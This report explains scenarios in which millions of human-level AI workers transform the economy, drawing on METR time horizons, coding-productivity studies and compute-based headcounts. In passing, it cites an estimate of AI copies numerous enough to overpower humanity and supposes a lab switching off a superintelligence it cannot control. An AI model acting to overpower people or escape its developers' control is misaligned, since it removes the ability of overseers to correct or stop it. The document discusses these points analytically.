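# Large AI workforces without superintelligence: how they could transform the world

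## What the scenario claims and the terms it uses

Large AI workforces without superintelligence are a family of scenarios about how AI could change the world economy and the balance of power. In these scenarios, companies and governments run tens or hundreds of millions of AI workers at once. Each writes software, drafts contracts, keeps accounts or plans experiments about as well as a skilled professional, and none thinks far beyond the level of the best people. The workers are unusual for their number, which multiplies every year. Proponents hold that this would be enough to change human life about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

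*Counting AGIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong about how many human-level systems could run when they first appear, estimates that a hundred million of them, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the United States workforce. The country had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, so the increase would be about three quarters. That would be a large one-off gain, but growth in their number matters more. If the hundred million doubled every year, far faster than any human population can grow, there would be 1.6 billion after four years, nearly twelve times the American full-time workforce.

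The industry can double the number of AI chips each year, at least for a while, but nobody can double the human population that fast. This is the core of the argument in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. If AI could fully substitute for human workers and labour is what holds growth back, it argues, the economy could grow many times faster than it does.

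In the NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek gives a historical reason to think that labour is what holds growth back. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce input. Population grew to the limit of what the land could feed, and labour was worth little. As machines and new technology accumulated, labour became scarce instead and wages rose. Living standards in the advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since. AI that does human work, even if it is no cleverer than people, would turn labour into something people can manufacture.

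### Transformative AI

The usual term for AI with consequences on this scale is transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. His short definition covers any AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as "the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since that leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a longer definition, which AI meets if it fits any one of these descriptions:

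- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that later gets wide credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, or both.
- A technology centred on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

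The description in terms of jobs and wages comes closest to an AI workforce, but it covers only what AI systems can do and at what price, not how many of them anyone can run. A system that could do most of the world's jobs at human cost, but only in ten thousand copies, would fit the description and might change rather little. Karnofsky allowed for such gaps. He wrote that neither definition strictly implies the other, only that AI meeting the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter.

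Economists have adopted a modified version of the short definition. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, attributes the definition to Karnofsky but adds that the transition happens much faster than the earlier revolutions did. His 2016 wording has no such condition, so a transformation that took a century, as the first phase of the Industrial Revolution did in Britain, would still count under it.

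People tend to think the definition describes a smaller change than it does. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who come across it misunderstand it, and suggested that talk of a "4th industrial revolution" may be part of the cause. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) found that consultants and the White House were using the word loosely too. They were already describing AI as "transforming" business and American life, but plainly did not mean anything like the arrival of farming. To separate these claims, the paper proposed three grades of transformation.

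| Grade | What changes | Historical analogue | AI that might do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain of society, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons and warfare | Drone swarms; widespread AI surveillance |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Practical language interfaces; automated decision-making across many industries |
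| Radically transformative | The same breadth, with changes extreme enough to show up in the basic measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks |

All the grades of transformation involve what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call practically irreversible change, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. Electricity is an example because removing it now would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people. The grades differ in breadth (how many parts of life change) and extremity (how much they change).

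Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" corresponds to the top grade in the table, although the table gives that name to the middle grade. An AI workforce that changed the economy only as much as electricity did would fall short of the scenario's claim. From here on, this report uses "transformative AI" in Karnofsky's sense.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also make a point that bears directly on the scenario. Systems could reach the top grade, they argue, as a collection of separate services that jointly replace most jobs, without any of them being a complete human-level mind. But they concede that a critic might say the opposite, that even human-level AI could not match the Industrial Revolution on its own. They note that historians have not agreed on any single technology that brought about a change of that size. Clusters of technologies seem to have done it, together with other changes in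 society. (They suggest that AI may be more like a cluster than like one invention, which helps the optimistic case somewhat.)

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

The term "transformative AI" is defined by the effects of AI, whereas the other terms in this debate concern its abilities. *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum by plex, Yaakov T and Worley, draws this contrast explicitly.

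Human-level AI is about as capable as skilled people at most of the work in question. It may be faster and cheaper, but its thinking is not much better than that of the best people. Two related terms are common in the literature. High-level machine intelligence, in the wording Karnofsky quotes, can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, which is a stricter standard.

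Superintelligence would be much more capable. Karnofsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Under this definition, a program that beats every human at chess, or at checking proofs, is not a superintelligence unless it can also outdo people at negotiation, engineering and nearly everything else.

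Whether AI is transformative is a separate question from whether it is superintelligent. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that analyse the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments to test them, and so speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did. These systems would be transformative even if they were ordinary or useless outside research. A laboratory could also build a system that outthinks everybody at everything, then switch it off after a week because the laboratory can't control it. That system would be a superintelligence, but it wouldn't have transformed the world. Karnofsky thought such a case unlikely, since he expected a superintelligence to be transformative, "though not definitely".

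Some well-known pictures of the future are similar to this scenario but don't quite match it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes of a "country of geniuses in a data center". Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, take this to mean millions of systems at or beyond the level of the world's brightest minds, each working 10 to 100 times faster than any human. Such systems would be at the upper edge of human-level AI or slightly beyond it. The economist Robin Hanson has described a society of emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* starts with automated workers and continues to superintelligence.

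### Compute, tokens, agents and AI workers

Everything an AI system does uses computing power, or compute. People in the field count it in elementary operations or in equivalents of a standard chip such as Nvidia's H100. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

Developers use compute for research, training and inference, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of all three. Training produces a model, the large set of numbers that encodes what the system has learned, and inference runs that model to do work. This split explains much of the scenario's appeal, because a company with a trained model that can do tax law needs only available chips to run a second copy, while a firm that wants a second human tax lawyer has to find someone who has spent years learning tax law.

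Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. An AI agent is one running instance of a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing a program, testing it and fixing the faults. Many agents can work on the same task. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new model formalized the famously long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. About 1,000 agents shared the work, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic lanza Fable 5.2* (2026).

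An AI worker is the amount of AI activity that does as much of a given kind of work in a day as one person does, so a thousand agents may amount to more or fewer than a thousand AI workers. An agent that finishes a person's eight-hour day of work in ten minutes, and keeps up that pace for eight hours, counts as 48 AI workers at that task. If somebody has to redo most of what the agent produces, it may count as less than one. The AI workforce is all the AI workers that the available compute can run at one time.

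Estimating how many AI workers a given amount of compute could run requires knowing how many tokens equal a day of human work, and that figure is uncertain. Epoch AI gives two estimates. The first is based on the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. The second is based on software tasks that had been timed with human programmers. OpenAI's model GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so a full day of human work would take 800,000 to 8 million. The same chips would therefore provide 3 to 33 times fewer workers under the second estimate. The figure also varies with the kind of work; for example, GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest. Any estimate of the number of AI workers is subject to this uncertainty and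 implicitly covers only the tasks the systems can do.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms, the case for the scenario comes down to four premises.

1. Human-level AI can do a large share of the work that people now do for pay.
2. Its owners can run it in numbers that rival the human workforce, and those numbers can grow far faster than any human workforce.
3. Numbers, speed and copying add enough that the AI workers do not need higher intelligence.
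4. More labour of this kind keeps raising output and discovery, despite the bottlenecks that remain.

If all four premises are true, AI would be transformative without being superintelligent, because it would cause a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. But any one of the premises could be false even if the others are true, and people who reject the conclusion often reject different premises.

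The two ideas people most often confuse are ability and numbers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a company like OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It added that this did not mean OpenAI could do 7 million people's jobs, because the models could not do everything those people do. The world's working population is also hundreds of times larger than 7 million, so on that hardware even AI that fully substituted for people would not have produced explosive growth (growth of world output at roughly ten times its recent pace). The case for the scenario therefore depends heavily on the number of digital workers continuing to multiply. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months.

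The workers' effect also depends on which fields they work in. Seven million is small compared with the world's workforce but far larger than the staff of the leading AI laboratories, which Epoch AI estimates to be on the order of 10,000 people. A workforce too small to change the whole economy might still change a single field a great deal, such as AI research.

Someone can accept that AI workers would be this capable and this numerous, and still doubt that they would add up to much more than a lot of competent work. The usual reply is that they would have advantages over a human workforce. They might work faster than people, and if they could learn on the job, millions of them could pool what each had learned, whereas human professions pass on experience slowly, through teaching. How far these advantages would make up for the lack of higher intelligence is the most distinctive question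 about this scenario, since the superintelligence scenarios don't depend on the answer.

A bottleneck is an input that stays scarce and so limits output however much of everything else people add. The economist Ben Jones, whose work Agrawal and colleagues summarise, argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would limit the speed of innovation even if AI intelligence were unlimited. A drug trial, for example, takes the same time whoever designed the drug. These bottlenecks would limit a workforce of human-level systems, but they would also limit superintelligence, perhaps more severely, because extra intelligence at one stage of research helps little while the next stage is delaying the work. Jones accordingly finds that covering a broad range of tasks matters more than narrow superintelligence. This finding favours the human-level workforce, provided that it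 can do a broad range of tasks.

Current AI does not yet match the scenario. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. Progress is weaker where success is hard to check. The evaluation group METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models had tried real tasks from Epoch AI's own office and none had yet met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

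## When an AI system can do a worker's job

Most of the evidence for the first premise, that human-level AI can do a large share of people's paid work, is about individual tasks. If a model fixes a bug, or reviews a contract about as well as a lawyer would, that counts as evidence that AI can do part of a programmer's or lawyer's work. But employers pay for whole jobs, and doing a job takes a good deal more than completing its listed tasks.

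### Tasks, jobs and adoption

A task is a single piece of work with a clear end, such as reconciling a month of invoices. A job combines tasks with the work that connects them, such as knowing which task matters today, dealing with the people involved, and answering for the result. A system that reconciles invoices perfectly may therefore still be very bad at running an accounts department. Adoption happens when an employer hands the work over. Even a system that could run the department would change nothing until a company let it do so.

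Suppose an accountant spends ten hours on each client's tax return, nine preparing it and one questioning the client and signing. If an AI system takes over all the preparation, the accountant can serve ten clients in the time one used to take. Nobody loses a job if the firm can find ten times as many clients, but if the number of clients stays the same, the firm needs only one accountant for every ten it had. In some jobs, automating 90% of the work would save no wages. For example, a pharmacy that must by law have a pharmacist on the premises whenever it is open would still have to employ one for all of those hours.

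The tenfold gain is a best case, because it assumes nobody has to check the AI's work. If checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, each return needs 2.8 hours of the accountant's time and the gain falls to about 3.6-fold. If checking takes half as long, her output less than doubles.

If each tax return still needs an hour of a person's time, the number of human accountants limits how much useful work AI accountants can do. More chips would supply more AI accountants, but the extra ones would have nothing to do. The scenario, in which the AI workforce multiplies every year, therefore needs systems that can do whole jobs, or jobs redesigned so that very little is left to people.

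### How METR measures the length of tasks

One way to estimate how close AI systems are to doing whole jobs is to measure the length of the tasks they can complete. METR proposed a measure called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

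METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

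p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. Combining small jobs does not lengthen the horizon, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones.

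A revised version of METR's original paper put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. GPT-5 later reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The original method stops working at roughly this point, because METR needs plenty of tasks that a model fails to find where it fails half the time, and few tasks in its suite are long enough. In May 2026 METR added an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. At 80% success the horizons are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) puts Mythos Preview at 4 hours on METR's chart.

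The growth has been fast by any measure. METR first estimated a doubling about every seven months since 2019. After enlarging its set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, adds tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially. Training that rewards answers a computer can check has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. But models failed to design useful tests and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

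The trend in time horizons looks more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that would mean a horizon anywhere from about 5 to about 28 hours.

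*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds a different problem. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Today's leading models are well past this range, so the problem mostly affects how to interpret the earlier part of the trend.

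The more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they don't, and METR's own list of differences supports him. A computer scores every task automatically, none of the tasks involves dealing with other agents, and few require using a limited resource sparingly or penalize mistakes. METR itself rejects the idea that an 8-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs. Its human testers start each task without knowing the project, so their times are comparable to those of a new hire or freelance contractor, who is much slower than someone who knows it. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Its paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends for other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, but with horizons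 at very different levels.

Naam estimates the gap using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He finds 80% success on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from a general index of model ability are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference arises because an expert may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's testers would. The rest is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's real-world figure would need about five doublings to grow 33-fold. That would take under two years at one doubling every four months, but Naam finds that the figure is growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

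### What a constant chance of failure does to long work

A 12-hour horizon isn't enough for most jobs, even though it is longer than a typical working day. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour of work. If it has an even chance of getting through 12 hours, its chance of getting through t hours is 0.5^(t/12), so it has about a 5.6% chance of failing in each hour.

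| Length of continuous work | Chance of finishing without a fatal mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 8 hours (a day) | 63% |
| 40 hours (a week) | 10% |
| 160 hours (a month) | about 1 in 10,000 |

An employer who wanted 99% reliability could trust this agent with about ten minutes of work at a time. To have an 80% chance of finishing a month-long project, the agent would need a 50% horizon of about 500 hours, some 41 times its 12 hours. That would take between five and six doublings, or a little under two years at four months per doubling.

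Real agents, however, do not fail at a constant rate. In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to its 50% horizon, and failed every time on another third. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded six times in a row on only one task in 64. OpenAI's internal figures also suggest that the failure rate is not constant. If it were, its agents' 46% success on two-to-four-hour research tasks would imply 80% success on tasks of about 50 minutes, but Naam's figure for 80% success is 16 minutes.

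Much of an agent's unreliability therefore depends on the kind of task, whatever its length. Employers can learn which tasks an agent does reliably and give it only those. But a job usually also includes tasks that the agent consistently gets wrong, and running it again, or running ten copies of it, will not help much with those.

People make mistakes too, but they get through a month of work because they notice many of their mistakes and colleagues catch others. Someone could do the same for the 12-hour agent by inspecting its work every four hours. If the failure rate stayed constant, each four-hour stretch would succeed 79% of the time. The agent could then finish a month of work, but someone would have to inspect it about 50 times and send it back about ten times.

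### What happened when programmers used AI

Programmers have used AI agents more heavily than almost anyone else, so software is the best place to see whether doing tasks faster leads to more output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a developer who was similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared what each did next.

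Demirer and colleagues found that the gains from AI coding tools shrank at every stage between writing code and shipping a product. With the full set of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, developers recorded 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes), worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases (packaged versions that users can install). Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. In four large app marketplaces, new apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them.

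Their explanation is that people still do the later stages, such as reviewing changes and managing releases, and that more code is a poor substitute for more of their time. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, which is low. Take a stage that combines code X with human effort H, with equal weights for illustration:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If both inputs start at 1, so does output. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by 26%. Almost the whole benefit arrives with the first doubling. (Many economists expect bottlenecks of this sort to limit the whole economy as well.)

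The limit lasts only as long as H stands for people, and would no longer hold if AI did the reviewing too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company where this began to happen. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests (sets of changes that programmers submit for checking before they are added to the product). The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

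Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Not all of this growth is due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer with their own past and with colleagues in the same month, and their main estimate of AI's effect was a factor of 1.46. Nobody assigned the tools at random, and the size of the effect depends on the method. The average gain after adoption is 42% in the simplest model, but only 14% and 18% under two methods that compare adopters with colleagues who had not yet started, and neither estimate is statistically firm.

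Developers produced about 12% more when they first started using AI, and doubled their earlier output only after about nine months. By the end, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. That share is close to the one in the accountant's case, but output per developer had only roughly doubled, far short of a tenfold increase.

The shortfall was in review, because pull requests grew 3.1-fold while reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company mostly stopped asking for the additional human review this would have required. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

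Code quality matters most for the scenario. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the company later reversed, and no sign of extra repairs soon afterwards. If that holds up, machines took over work that had been limited by human capacity in less than a year, as the first premise requires. But these are coarse measures over a short period, and they would miss code that works today but that nobody will understand in three years. Pull requests are also only a proxy for useful output. He and colleagues treat the case as an upper bound because the company was enthusiastic and had an unlimited budget.

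### Delegation in other kinds of work

Outside software, the evidence comes mainly from asking people. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos ran in July, asking 1,106 employed American adults about ten common office tasks. One in five respondents said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, reported by 7.1% of respondents.

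This is the most direct evidence so far that AI is taking over work that employers used to give to people. Taking over a task is still far from replacing a worker, since a contractor who loses one task may have many others. People also still use AI mostly for assistance. Among people who design software or computer systems as part of their work, 57% use AI for it, but only 10% say AI does all or nearly all of the task. That share is below 7% for every other task.

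Respondents used 66% of the AI's output unchanged or with minor edits, and substantially reworked or redid only 5%. They reported saving time on 53% of the tasks where AI did most or all of the work, compared with 37% of those where it did part. About one task in six took longer than before. These figures are self-reported, and workers may have given AI the tasks it was already good at, which would produce the same pattern.

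In an earlier survey from 2026, Epoch AI found that AI had replaced existing tasks for 27% of employed people who used it at work and created new ones for 21%. The inspector from the earlier calculation would be in the second group.

### How fast employers can change

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that even if AI systems could do whole jobs tomorrow, employers might still take decades to use them. The essay separates progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both of these from diffusion, the spread of a technology through society. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that diffusion moves only as fast as people change their habits, companies their organisation and governments the law, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

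Their main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when owners rebuilt the factory around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took about forty years from the first power stations. A better motor would not have made this much quicker. Kapoor's view of the technology itself has not softened much. Commenting on METR's new tests in November 2026, he welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended ones.

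A common argument is that AI workers would fit into existing jobs, so companies could adopt them quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described such a system as a "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness* (2024). It would read the same email as a human colleague, use the same software and take instructions from the same manager. Companies already know how to hire a remote contractor, check the first few pieces of work and end the contract if the work is bad, so they would not have to reorganize around an AI worker. Aschenbrenner expected weaker systems to take longer to integrate, and thought drop-in workers might arrive before companies had finished integrating the weaker ones.

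The studies above support both sides in part. AI tools can spread quickly. He and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily, and the company they studied went from almost no AI-written pull requests to about 90% in little more than a year. In Epoch AI's survey, people had used AI in place of a coworker or contractor, as the reply predicts. But He and colleagues also found that the order to double output had little immediate effect. The gains came over the following ten months, while developers learned to use the tools and the company rebuilt its review process. The researchers compare this to the computers of the 1970s to 1990s, which raised productivity only after companies had changed how they worked.

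Much of the disagreement turns on whether a system can do all of a job or only most of it. A system that does everything an employee does can replace the employee with little reorganisation, and adopting it would be a lot like hiring. If a system does only 90% of the job, somebody has to decide who does the rest, who checks the system's work and who is to blame when it goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this slow institutional work, and all the systems in these studies are of this second kind. The drop-in argument may well be right about systems that can do the whole job, which are not yet available, but it would still not apply to the pharmacy, where the obstacle is a law.

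New companies might avoid some of this because they never had the old jobs. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference. If it does, AI workers could spread fastest through firms that start out with them, and an economy would then adopt them about as quickly as those firms can take customers from older ones.

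## How many AI workers the world's chips can run

How quickly employers adopt AI workers matters only if there are a great many to adopt. The second premise is that owners of human-level AI can run enough copies of it to rival the human workforce in size. Nobody can count AI workers directly, so every estimate of their number is the available computing power divided by the computing power needed to do one worker's labour.

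The numerator, the computing available to run models, is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate put OpenAI's stock at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 800,000 to 1.4 million. It estimated that about 480,000 of them were running models, and that chips doing this work reach 5% to 30% of their peak speed. Together, these figures give roughly 10^25 operations a day. The denominator is much harder to estimate because it depends on how much computing is equivalent to a day of human work, and estimates of that differ by factors of hundreds.

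### Dividing by the brain

An older method takes the human brain as the unit. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough to match what a brain does. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one brain needs about 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day, and OpenAI's 10^25 would supply about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000. (These brains never sleep. Counting eight-hour workers would triple the number.)

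The result depends on the assumed 10^15 operations a second. The same chips would supply more than 10 million workers if 10^13 were enough, and about a thousand if matching a brain took 10^17.

Carlsmith's estimate also assumes that somebody has the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create. The language models that companies have now need far less computing than the brain estimate implies. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion operations to produce a token. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 8 tokens a second. GPT-5 can therefore keep pace with human thought, at least in words, on roughly 1 to 5 trillion operations a second, which is 200 to 1,200 times less than 10^15. Replacing the brain estimate with the language model figure accounts for most of the difference between the lowest and highest headcounts.

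The brain method is hard to defend for present-day systems, since it describes a machine that nobody is running. But thinking in words is only part of what a brain does. If systems that match the rest need much more computing than GPT-5, the low headcount would be more plausible.

### Reusing the chips that trained the model

A company that has just trained a model has the use of the chips that trained it, and it can run copies of the model on them. Training takes about 6 operations for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and each token of training text. Running the model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token it writes. Take a model with P parameters and D tokens of training text, a training run of T seconds, and copies that each write r tokens a second. The chips supply 6PD/T operations a second and one copy needs 2Pr, so

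number of copies = (6PD/T) / (2Pr) = 3D / (Tr)

A model's size does not affect how many copies its developer can run on the chips used to train it. A bigger model takes more computing power to run, but training it also takes more chips, by the same factor. For training runs of a given length, the number of copies increases with the amount of training text.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made this calculation for GPT-4. His assumptions amount to training on about 10 trillion tokens of text over 115 days. If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, that gives 300,000 copies. He assumed each later generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the text, so he expected 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. The parameters did not grow that way. Davidson assumed GPT-4 had about 500 billion, whereas Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion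 for each token.

Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated perhaps 100 million human-equivalents for the first human-level systems. His estimate is so high partly because he assumed that a person's inner monologue runs at only 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of Davidson's rate. Amodei uses similar reasoning for his "country of geniuses". He expects the clusters of around 2027 to be able to run millions of copies of the models they train. At 10 to 100 times human speed, one million copies would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. Karnofsky, who was examining whether such a population could overpower humanity, estimated that several hundred million copies could run for about a year.

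Chips work less efficiently when they serve a model than when they train one. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, assumed that they reach 30% to 40% of peak speed in training but about 10% in serving users. That would cut Davidson's 300,000 copies to between 75,000 and 100,000. But Dean also estimated that training took only about 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, so the company could run more copies by using its other chips too. Both corrections matter less than the assumption, built into r, that a copy writing at a person's pace also does a person's work.

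### Counting tokens

For a more direct measure of the work, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day. It first divided 10^25 operations by the 100 to 600 billion that each token takes, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens. It then made a second estimate from customer use. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each that makes 16 trillion. Other companies' programs, which use the model directly, might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion.

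If a person thinks at a rate of 240,000 tokens a day, 19 trillion tokens a day would match the output of about 80 million people. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is as useful as a token of human thought, which Epoch AI doubted. METR's software tasks imply a rate of 800,000 to 8 million tokens per worker per day, which would reduce the equivalent workforce to between 2.4 and 24 million people.

I think the task-based figure deserves more weight because it counts finished work, whereas the thinking-speed figure counts a page of muddled reasoning as much as a page of clear reasoning.

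This estimate is still generous because it assumes every attempt succeeds. If a model fails on half of its attempts, it uses twice as many tokens per finished task, and the headcount halves.

Epoch AI could not tell how many human tokens one GPT-5 token is worth, so it combined the two conversions and got a median of 7 million digital workers. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff. The median is near the middle of the task-based range and about 70 times the result of the brain method (Epoch AI gives the gap as around 500 times, which does not match its own figures). The 90% interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million, a factor of 750.

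Seven million workers on one company's 480,000 H100-equivalents is about 15 workers for each. If every AI chip in Stanford HAI's count of 17.1 million H100-equivalents ran a model like GPT-5 equally well, the world total would be about 250 million workers, nearly twice the American full-time workforce. Scaling the interval in the same way gives a range of 14 million to 11 billion. In practice, most of those chips were doing other work. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, and Dean expected most of the AI chips at Google and Meta in 2024 to be serving recommendation systems.

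### Counting agents by chip memory

For agents on long tasks, memory can run out before computing power does. An agent has to keep what it has already read and written in a store called the KV cache, which takes up the chip's fastest memory. Hundreds of agents can share one copy of the model, but each needs its own cache.

Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, come from text already in the cache. If only fresh text counts as work, a headcount of AI workers based on all those tokens would be more than six times too high. Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion avoids this problem because it estimates the tokens that models generate. Epoch AI checks it against a figure of 35 trillion a day for Google, but that figure counts tokens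 processed, so the check is looser than it appears.

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the world's AI chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on today's most capable models. They start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They convert these shipments into an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300s, a recent chip, and multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can run at once. They base the number of agents per chip on benchmarks of how well chips serve models and on the cost of an hour of an agent's time.

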